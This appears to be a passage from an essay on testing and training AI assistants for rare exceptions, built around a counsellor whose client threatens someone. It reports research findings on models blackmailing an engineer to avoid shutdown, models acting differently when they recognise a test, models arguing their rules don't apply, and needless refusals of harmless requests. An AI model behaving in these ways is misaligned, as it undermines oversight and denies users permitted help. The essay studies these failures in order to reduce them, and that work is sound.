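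An average can also hide a few disasters among many harmless cases. Suppose model A does 1 unit of harm in each of 10,000 conversations, while model B does 10,000 units in one conversation and none in the rest. Both average 1 unit per conversation. Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, distinguishes the two models. Over the worst 0.1 per cent of conversations, model A averages 1 unit of harm and model B averages 1,000.

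This measure works only if the worst cases are in the test. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would almost always lack a one-in-a-million exception, so a model that failed only on that exception would look perfect. Testers can add such cases deliberately and reduce their weight to match their real frequency.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

An assistant that gets the counsellor's case right 99.99 per cent of the time would probably pass 300 tests without an error, but would still fail about 100 times in a million such conversations. These failures can come from unusual wordings of the prompt or from unlikely replies to an ordinary prompt, and researchers have developed ways to estimate both.

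Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular next token. Their models had only one to four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find these probabilities, they ran each model on more than four billion inputs, but they allowed the methods only about 65,000 runs.

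One approach was importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, samples mostly from those, and scales the results down to correct for the oversampling. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. Extrapolation might still work when nobody can find a triggering input, which importance sampling requires.

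Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from small tests of full-sized assistants to much larger deployments. They measured the probability p that a reply to each prompt would show some unwanted behaviour, then tracked how the highest p grew as they added prompts. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts should divide −ln p for the worst prompt by roughly the same factor.

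Suppose the worst of 100 versions of the counsellor's notes has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of producing a cover-up, and the worst of 1,000 versions has a 1-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If each further tenfold increase in versions divides −ln p by 1.5 again, the forecast is 0.2 per cent for the worst of 10,000 versions and 1.7 per cent for the worst of 100,000. A developer could use this to predict a serious failure from a test in which no version looked dangerous.

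Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not much more. The method also assumes that future users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. That assumption would fail if people began using the assistant for something new or deliberately looked for its weaknesses.

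Checking only one reply per prompt can miss harmful replies that a model gives rarely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply. When it replied 10,000 times to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

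They then found a cheaper way to estimate the rates, by altering the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often. If q is the altered model, p the original, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

(1/k) Σ h(x_i) p(x_i)/q(x_i).

For example, if a tenth of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the original's rate of harmful replies is about 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewordings of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so testers need many versions of the counsellor's notes.

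Later in 2026, Reichherzer and colleagues introduced another method, ALE, which reverses and amplifies the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning until failures become common. It measures the failure rate there and extrapolates back. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies, it could estimate rates down to around 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. It requires both copies of the model, which a developer would have after training a model on exceptions.

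*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but devotes more of the sampling to half-written replies that look likely to end badly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. In tests on small models, a method that tended to overestimate the risk generally did worse when both errors counted equally, but better when underestimates counted much more.

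These methods are most useful for an assistant that already handles an exception well. An assistant that never learned the exception will fail on the counsellor's prompt most of the time, so a handful of replies will show the problem. The methods also need a definition of failure, so they can't uncover an exception nobody has thought of.

### Tests that models recognise and judges that err

A good score means less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Matched pairs are easy to recognise because they are short, tidy and dependent on one dramatic fact. Testers can make them less obvious by placing that fact deep in several pages of realistic notes. They can also keep the pairs out of later training data by not publishing them. If scores on the obvious and disguised versions differ widely, recognition is probably affecting the results. Similar scores wouldn't rule this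 out, since the model might recognise both versions.

Replaying real conversations avoids artificial prompts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues, who do this with a new model before its release. However, like any natural sample, replayed conversations contain very few exceptions.

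There are usually too many replies for people to read, so another model judges them. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, from −10 to 10. The ratings flipped from positive to negative between models 48 per cent of the time. Having the models rank texts against one another only reduced this to 29 per cent. Testers can probably get more reliable judgements by asking a more specific question, such as whether a reply tells the counsellor she may warn the woman, rather than how strongly it values human life.

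Even a fairly accurate judge can misestimate a low failure rate. If 10 of 10,000 replies are failures and the judge catches them all but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good replies, it will report about 110 failures. A judge with the same blind spot as the assistant would undercount failures, because it would pass every cover-up.

The usual remedy is to have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including passes, and correct the total for the errors they find. Li and colleagues tried this on records of coding agents, as part of a procedure for deciding when to stop testing. People had to check only 896 decisions instead of 3,045, but the correction adds uncertainty, so the test had to cover 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

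### Who decides what counts as an exception

Testers can measure exception recall only if the right answers are already settled. The counsellor's case is fairly easy to settle, but the case of the patient who refuses to let a doctor report an infectious disease is harder, because the law conflicts with the American Nurses Association's position. If testers counted that case as an exception, a model that agreed with the association would lose points for holding a minority view rather than for missing an exception.

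A panel of people with different backgrounds can help separate accepted exceptions from disputed ones. Testers would count a case toward recall only if nearly all the panel accepted the exception, and report the disputed cases separately. They should also state the jurisdiction in each prompt, since the law may require a warning in one place and only permit it in another. If they publish the source of each exception, critics can remove the exceptions they reject and recalculate the score.

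People who agree about values can still disagree about exceptions. Two people may both think that privacy and public health matter, for example, but disagree about whether a doctor should report a patient. Sorensen and colleagues asked 613 people from a range of social groups whether they agreed with the values, rights and duties listed for 100 situations. They found no significant differences between the groups, but this doesn't show that the groups would agree about exceptions.

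### Exceptions nobody has listed

Testers can roughly estimate how many exceptions their list is missing by compiling two lists from different sources. Suppose professional codes yield 200 exceptions, interviews with counsellors yield 150, and 100 appear in both. The interviews include half of the exceptions in the codes. If they also include half of all exceptions, there are about 300 in total, of which the two lists contain 250. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, but counsellors learn many exceptions from the codes, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

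Another method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses a random sample of cases. Suppose testers sort 2,000 real cases of exceptions into types, and 60 of the types appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share, meaning the chance that the next case is of a type not in the sample, is

(number of types seen once) / (number of cases) = 60/2,000 = 3 per cent.

The reason is that if you set aside one of the 2,000 cases at random, there is a 3 per cent chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 1,999. The next new case should therefore have about the same chance of belonging to a type not found among the 2,000.

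The estimate doesn't show how many types are missing. The same 60 singletons could occur if the sample had missed about 30 types that each make up 1 in 1,000 cases, or about 3,000 types that each make up 1 in 100,000.

Measured coverage also depends on how finely the testers divide the cases. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the idea to types that appear too rarely to be reliable, such as fewer than five times. In recordings from motion sensors, 14 activities became 78 types when also divided by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement. With still finer divisions, about 95 per cent of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples.

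A client's threats to a third party could count as one type of exception or hundreds, depending on whether the victim's age, the client's wording and the local law count as differences. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes already in place wouldn't have prevented it.

Testers will also want to keep sampling until the unseen share looks small enough, but if they check after every case and stop at the first good result, they will tend to stop during a lucky run. Li and colleagues solve this with an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some limit, such as 10 per cent. In a simple version, the gambler's money grows by a tenth after each case without a new failure and falls by nine-tenths after each case with one.

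If the true chance is exactly 10 per cent, the bet is fair, because 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the chance is higher, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter how often the testers look, so the testers can safely stop when the gambler gets there. If no new failures appear from the start, this takes 32 cases. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because the frequent new failures early in testing would ruin a gambler who bet from the beginning.

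Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds. The chance of a new kind of failure started at around 15 per cent and slowly fell below 10 per cent. Their upper limit on this chance was tighter than limits based on Good-Turing, including one that is valid only if testers check it once, at a time fixed in advance.

Both methods measure how often the unseen types occur, not how much is at stake in them. The missing 3 per cent could consist only of minor exceptions, or it could include the counsellor's exception. Pal and colleagues define a version of the unseen share that weights each type by its risk. Testers could estimate it by adding up the stakes of the types they saw once, rather than counting those types. The estimate would be about right on average over many samples, but nearly every sample of 2,000 would miss an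 exception that makes up only one in ten million cases, however grave it is.

A larger sample can still miss the rarest cases. Li and colleagues note that no amount of sampling can establish a limit on the expected harm if a failure too rare to detect can do unlimited damage. To find such exceptions, testers have to search sources other than sampled conversations, such as court records and inquests, or ask experts to imagine situations that haven't happened yet.

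## Training changes that could protect rare cases

If tests show that an assistant mishandles the counsellor's case, the right repair depends on why it fails. If no training example contains the exception, giving exceptions more weight won't help, and developers would need to add examples. If the examples exist but ordinary cases far outnumber them, giving them more weight might be enough. Neither change helps with an exception that nobody has thought of.

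### Adding the missing cases

Collecting exceptions from real use is slow, for training as well as testing. A model can write fifty examples in a few minutes, and a counsellor could probably check them in a day.

Developers already do this for safety in general. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company built the safety data for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. In each round, the developers trained a model, looked for prompts that made it assist with harm or refuse harmless requests, and added those prompts to the next round's data. Safety examples made up only 1.6 per cent of the fine-tuning data for the model that taught Beam its safety behaviour. Beam then refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Targeted data can evidently be a small part of the training data, though averages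 over broad kinds of harm could still hide a missed exception.

It is harder to get the model to handle cases that aren't on the list. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using invented dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They traced the misbehaviour mainly to safety data that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with tools. Without relevant examples, the model seems to have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs, partly from science fiction.

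The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after further training on different data, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with replies that also give ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
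| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on the advice data also did better on a broader check of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on data closely resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who trains on every exception in a test set could get a perfect score without learning whether the model can handle new exceptions, so some exceptions should stay out of training.

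Varying the settings also helped. When Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools and more complicated instructions to ordinary safety exercises but kept the users' requests the same, the model improved faster on the dilemmas. This suggests teaching the counsellor's exception with threats that appear in letters, transcripts and insurance forms as well as case notes.

But a model that declines to blackmail someone is following a familiar rule, not making an exception to one. Some of the best training replies in these experiments came from a model told to follow established rules and norms. The results therefore show that teaching reasons helps a model apply a rule in new situations. The counsellor needs almost the opposite, an assistant that recognises when a rule should not apply. An assistant trained this way could follow the norm of confidentiality too strictly and advise her to keep the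 threat secret. A direct test would train a model on exceptions from medicine and law, then check whether it finds the one in counselling.

### Weighting by stakes

When the preference data does contain the exception, a developer can make it count for more. The simplest way is to multiply each pair's term in the Bradley-Terry loss by s_i, the harm of getting that pair wrong:

L = −Σ s_i log σ(r(x_i, y_i⁺) − r(x_i, y_i⁻)).

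If 10 of 100,000 pairs are exceptions, and each exception has a weight of 1,000 while every other pair has a weight of 1, the exceptions make up about 9 per cent of the total weight instead of 0.01 per cent. A reward model that gets them wrong then has a noticeably higher loss.

Giving rare cases more weight in training can't help a reward model that represents the notes the same way with and without the threat. If 1 training pair in 10,000 favours disclosure, the model scores secrecy 9.2 points higher than disclosure. Multiplying that pair's weight by s reduces the gap to ln(9,999/s), which is still 2.3 at s = 1,000. Above s = 9,999, the model scores disclosure higher for every client, whether or not the notes contain the threat.

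Even a model that can recognise threats will sometimes be unsure. If it thinks the chance of a real threat is p, and missing one is s times as bad as a needless disclosure, it should favour disclosure when

p > 1/(1 + s).

With s = 99, a 1 per cent chance is enough. Needless disclosures would then far outnumber justified ones in the doubtful cases, which is right only if the harm ratio really is 99. A developer can also apply the weighting twice by accident, since making 100 copies of each exception and giving each copy a weight of 100 is the same as using a weight of 10,000.

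Beam's training shows this sort of overshoot. Its safety exercises had five harmful requests for each harmless one. During reinforcement learning, the teacher model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent in relative terms, but its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. A later stage, which merged its behaviour with that of a more capable model, reversed about half of the gain and most of the loss. Reflection also found that a larger teacher with the same data made nearly half as many needless refusals but did slightly worse on harmful requests.

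Heavy weights also magnify mistakes in the labels. One mislabelled exception in the example above does as much damage as 1,000 mislabelled ordinary pairs. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σs_i)²/Σs_i², gives about 1,200 pairs instead of 100,000, because each of the ten exceptions counts so heavily. It would be wise to have several people check those ten labels before weighting the pairs. The model may also memorise the wording of the exceptions, since there are still only ten.

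### Training for the worst group or the worst cases

Worst-group training avoids having to choose a weight for each pair. The developer sorts the data into groups and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise max_g E[loss | group g].

Suppose one model errs on 1 per cent of ordinary cases and 80 per cent of threats, and another errs on 3 per cent and 10 per cent. If threats are rare enough, the first has the lower average error rate, but worst-group training favours the second. However, someone has to define the groups in advance. If "threats to a third party" isn't one of them, the counsellor's case falls into a larger group, whose low average loss hides errors on it. If a small group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high however well the model has learned, so training keeps concentrating on it.

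Risk-sensitive objectives need no named groups. The best known uses conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, which a developer can calculate as

CVaR_α(L) = min_c {c + (1/α) E[max(L − c, 0)]}.

The best value of c is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. With eight prompts and α = 25 per cent, CVaR is the average of the two worst losses. If model A has a loss of 0 on seven prompts and 8 on the last, while model B has a loss of 1.5 on all eight, model A has the lower mean loss (1 against 1.5), but model B has the lower CVaR (1.5 against 4). If the losses don't account for harm, the "worst" cases are only those the model predicts worst, and many of them will be trivial or mislabelled.

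In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) tried such objectives on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels which answer people preferred and, separately, how harmful each answer is. They started with a method that trains a model to write answers a judge would prefer to a rival's. The standard version maximises the average chance of winning. Their versions put extra weight on the rival answers that the model does worst against, using either CVaR or an "entropic" objective, in which the weight grows exponentially as outcomes get worse.

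In the tests, an answer won only if a judge preferred it and it was safer than the rival answer. The table shows the win rate on the worst 12.5 per cent of prompts.

| Training objective | Random prompts | Safety and preference labels conflict | Most severe harms | Mild harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic, setting 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, setting 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
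| CVaR, worst 25% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 56.5 | 49.4 |
| CVaR, worst 12.5% | 30.8 | 34.2 | 56.8 | 48.6 |

The conflict column is the most relevant to the counsellor, who might well prefer a discreet reply to a safe one. All four risk-sensitive objectives did better there than the average objective, though the smallest gain was only 0.4 points. On the most severe harms, three of the four did slightly worse. Training on the worst 12.5 per cent did not give the best results on the worst 12.5 per cent of prompts.

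These figures don't fully support Horwitz and colleagues' claim that the risk-sensitive methods are uniformly better. Each test used 100 samples, so the result for the worst 12.5 per cent rests on about a dozen, and the 27.1 in the first column has a reported spread of 12.3 points either way. The result is encouraging, but only for one setting of one objective. The trained models' results also varied three to five times less from one sample to the next than the starting model's, which makes them more predictable but works against methods that try to restore varied answers.

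The experiment provides little evidence about cases as rare as the counsellor's. CVaR can multiply a case's weight by at most 1/α, so with α at 12.5 per cent, a one-in-10,000 exception makes up at most 0.08 per cent of the objective. The exception would fill the worst fraction only if α were 1/10,000. In Horwitz and colleagues' theorem, other things equal, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the largest weight, which means a factor of 64 when α is 12.5 per cent and 100 million when it is 1/10,000. Far fewer comparisons may be enough in practice, but writing more examples of the exception looks like less work.

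### Rare good answers are a different problem

Some methods with "tail" in the name protect something else. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, want a model to keep producing rare answers that score very highly. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. Theirs instead maximises, for each prompt x,

J(x) = ∫₀¹ log p(x, τ) dτ,

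where p(x, τ) is the chance that an answer scores above τ, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The slope of log p is 1/p, so a score that the model reaches in 1 per cent of its answers gets 100 times the emphasis it would get in ordinary training. In a maze task, models that began with a success rate of 0.01 per cent learned to succeed, whereas standard methods failed.

This method could help an assistant that already warns the counsellor in 1 per cent of its replies, if the reward model scores the warning highly and at least one warning turns up among the sampled replies. It also gives more weight to prompts the assistant seldom gets right. But the objective still averages over prompts in proportion to their frequency, so a prompt that never appears contributes nothing. Nor does the objective account for harm. If the reward model overrates a polished legal memo on why the counsellor must stay silent,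 the method will reinforce that memo even more strongly.

### Writing the exception down

Fifty examples might not show a model where an exception ends, but a sentence can state the limit directly, for instance that confidentiality no longer applies when there is a serious threat against an identifiable person.

Anthropic's published guidance leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's does. Anthropic tries to explain its reasons so that Claude can apply broad principles in situations nobody described. *Claude's Constitution* says that clear rules are predictable but can lead to bad results when followed rigidly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a document favouring judgement should, in principle, cope better with new circumstances. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model direct instructions and a chain of command for settling conflicts between them. OpenAI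 doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, since that would make the company a judge of morality at a very broad level, but it does let the document's stated aims settle ambiguous cases. Anthropic's approach would probably make a model more likely to recognise an exception that neither document mentions, but also more likely to accept a bad excuse.

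A model still has to learn a written exception through training. For Beam, a model was first given the safety policy and answered requests with it. A judge removed bad answers, and another model rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer sounded like someone reciting the policy. Beam's teacher then trained on the results without seeing the policy, so it had to learn to recall the principles unaided.

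Whether this escapes the frequency problem depends on how the developer chooses the prompts. If they come from ordinary use, a sentence about threats to third parties will matter in 1 of every 10,000 examples, just as before. Kutasov and colleagues instead divided the constitution into sections and wrote scenarios for each. If a document has 200 clauses and each gets 50 scenarios, the exception gets 50 of the 10,000 examples, however rarely it comes up in life. Writing principles down thus lets developers choose how often a rare exception appears in training, an advantage that seems to deserve more attention than it gets.

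The document also helps with grading. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude was given the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote each reply. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour after training was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. A grader given the exception doesn't have to recall it, and models are generally much better at applying an exception someone has just stated.

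*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a model trained on revised answers learns which revisions count as compliant, not what the principle means. Against this, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none of them aimed at blackmail, and blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better. So the training taught more than a list of approved answers. But 19 per cent is still high, and the trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

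Finished models also don't always follow the written specification. OpenAI measured overall compliance with its Model Spec at 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. This may be partly because the people and models that label answers have a good deal of discretion even under a detailed document, according to research cited in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025).

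Later training can also undo what a model has learned. The improvements from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but only in exercises that already rewarded harmless behaviour. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for rules made little difference once training rewarded breaking those rules, and that models often argued that their rules didn't apply.

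### Excuses and fixed prohibitions

People can make up a story to fit any exception an assistant accepts. If a clinic's assistant has learned that confidentiality has an exception when a life is in danger, a man looking for his former wife could claim that she is about to hurt their child and ask for her new address. The counsellor already knows the secret and wants advice, so a false story would gain her very little, whereas this man wants the private information itself. Training examples could teach this difference by presenting the same emergency twice, once with a request for advice and once with a request for private information.

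Developers prohibit a few acts without exception. Anthropic calls these prohibitions hard constraints, and Fortune (2026) gives the example of never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. The model doesn't have to weigh anything when it follows a fixed prohibition, so a clever argument is less likely to sway it. However, it will give the wrong answer whenever a real exception comes up. Those errors are worth accepting if helping a dishonest user would do, say, a million times as much harm as helping an honest one would do good.

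Confidentiality, however, can't be handled by an absolute rule, because never disclosing would fail the woman and always disclosing would fail nearly every other client. A developer could forbid the assistant to help conceal a planned killing, which would prevent the worst reply. But the assistant would still need judgement to distinguish a real plan from a violent dream, and to tell the counsellor what she may do about a plan.

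### Asking a person

For exceptions that nobody foresaw, the assistant can stop and ask. If the chance that a case is an exception is p, the harm of missing it is H and the cost of asking is c, asking is worthwhile when

pH > c.

When H is 10,000 times c, a chance of 1 in 10,000 is enough. But the assistant has to estimate the chance to be at least that high. If it hasn't learned that the exception exists, it may classify the case as routine paperwork with high confidence.

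There is little evidence that models are uncertain in the right places, and some evidence that they aren't. Kutasov and colleagues tried using their preference model to select good training answers for the blackmail dilemmas, and this worked even worse than removing bad behaviour. They believe neither the preference model nor Claude was well calibrated about appropriate behaviour in those dilemmas. Sampling many answers and looking for disagreement can also fail, since Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo models kept repeating the same misconceptions. The score ranges in Siththaranjan and colleagues' reward models wouldn't help either, because they reflect disagreement among raters.

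Training can make models defer more. In the blackmail experiments, the best near-copy data came from instructions telling the model to admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. But a model that defers more may still defer at the wrong times. GPT-4.1 mini referred most of the business decisions in Kawarada and colleagues' study to a superior, including many that people made themselves.

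Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of exceptions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. If exceptions are 1 in 10,000, it flags about 111 ordinary conversations for each exception it catches. Across a billion conversations, strangers would have to review about 10 million, and they would read many clients' secrets. Asking the counsellor herself would take far less work and intrude less on clients' privacy. The assistant could ask whether she thinks the client means it, and the question alone might make her reconsider.

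An agent can also have a standing instruction to ask before any step that is hard to undo, such as deleting records or changing the clinic's intake forms. The agent doesn't have to notice anything unusual, so the instruction covers some exceptions that nobody has listed. It wouldn't make the agent ask about the counsellor's request, because she can reword her notes at any time, even though the woman has only until Saturday.
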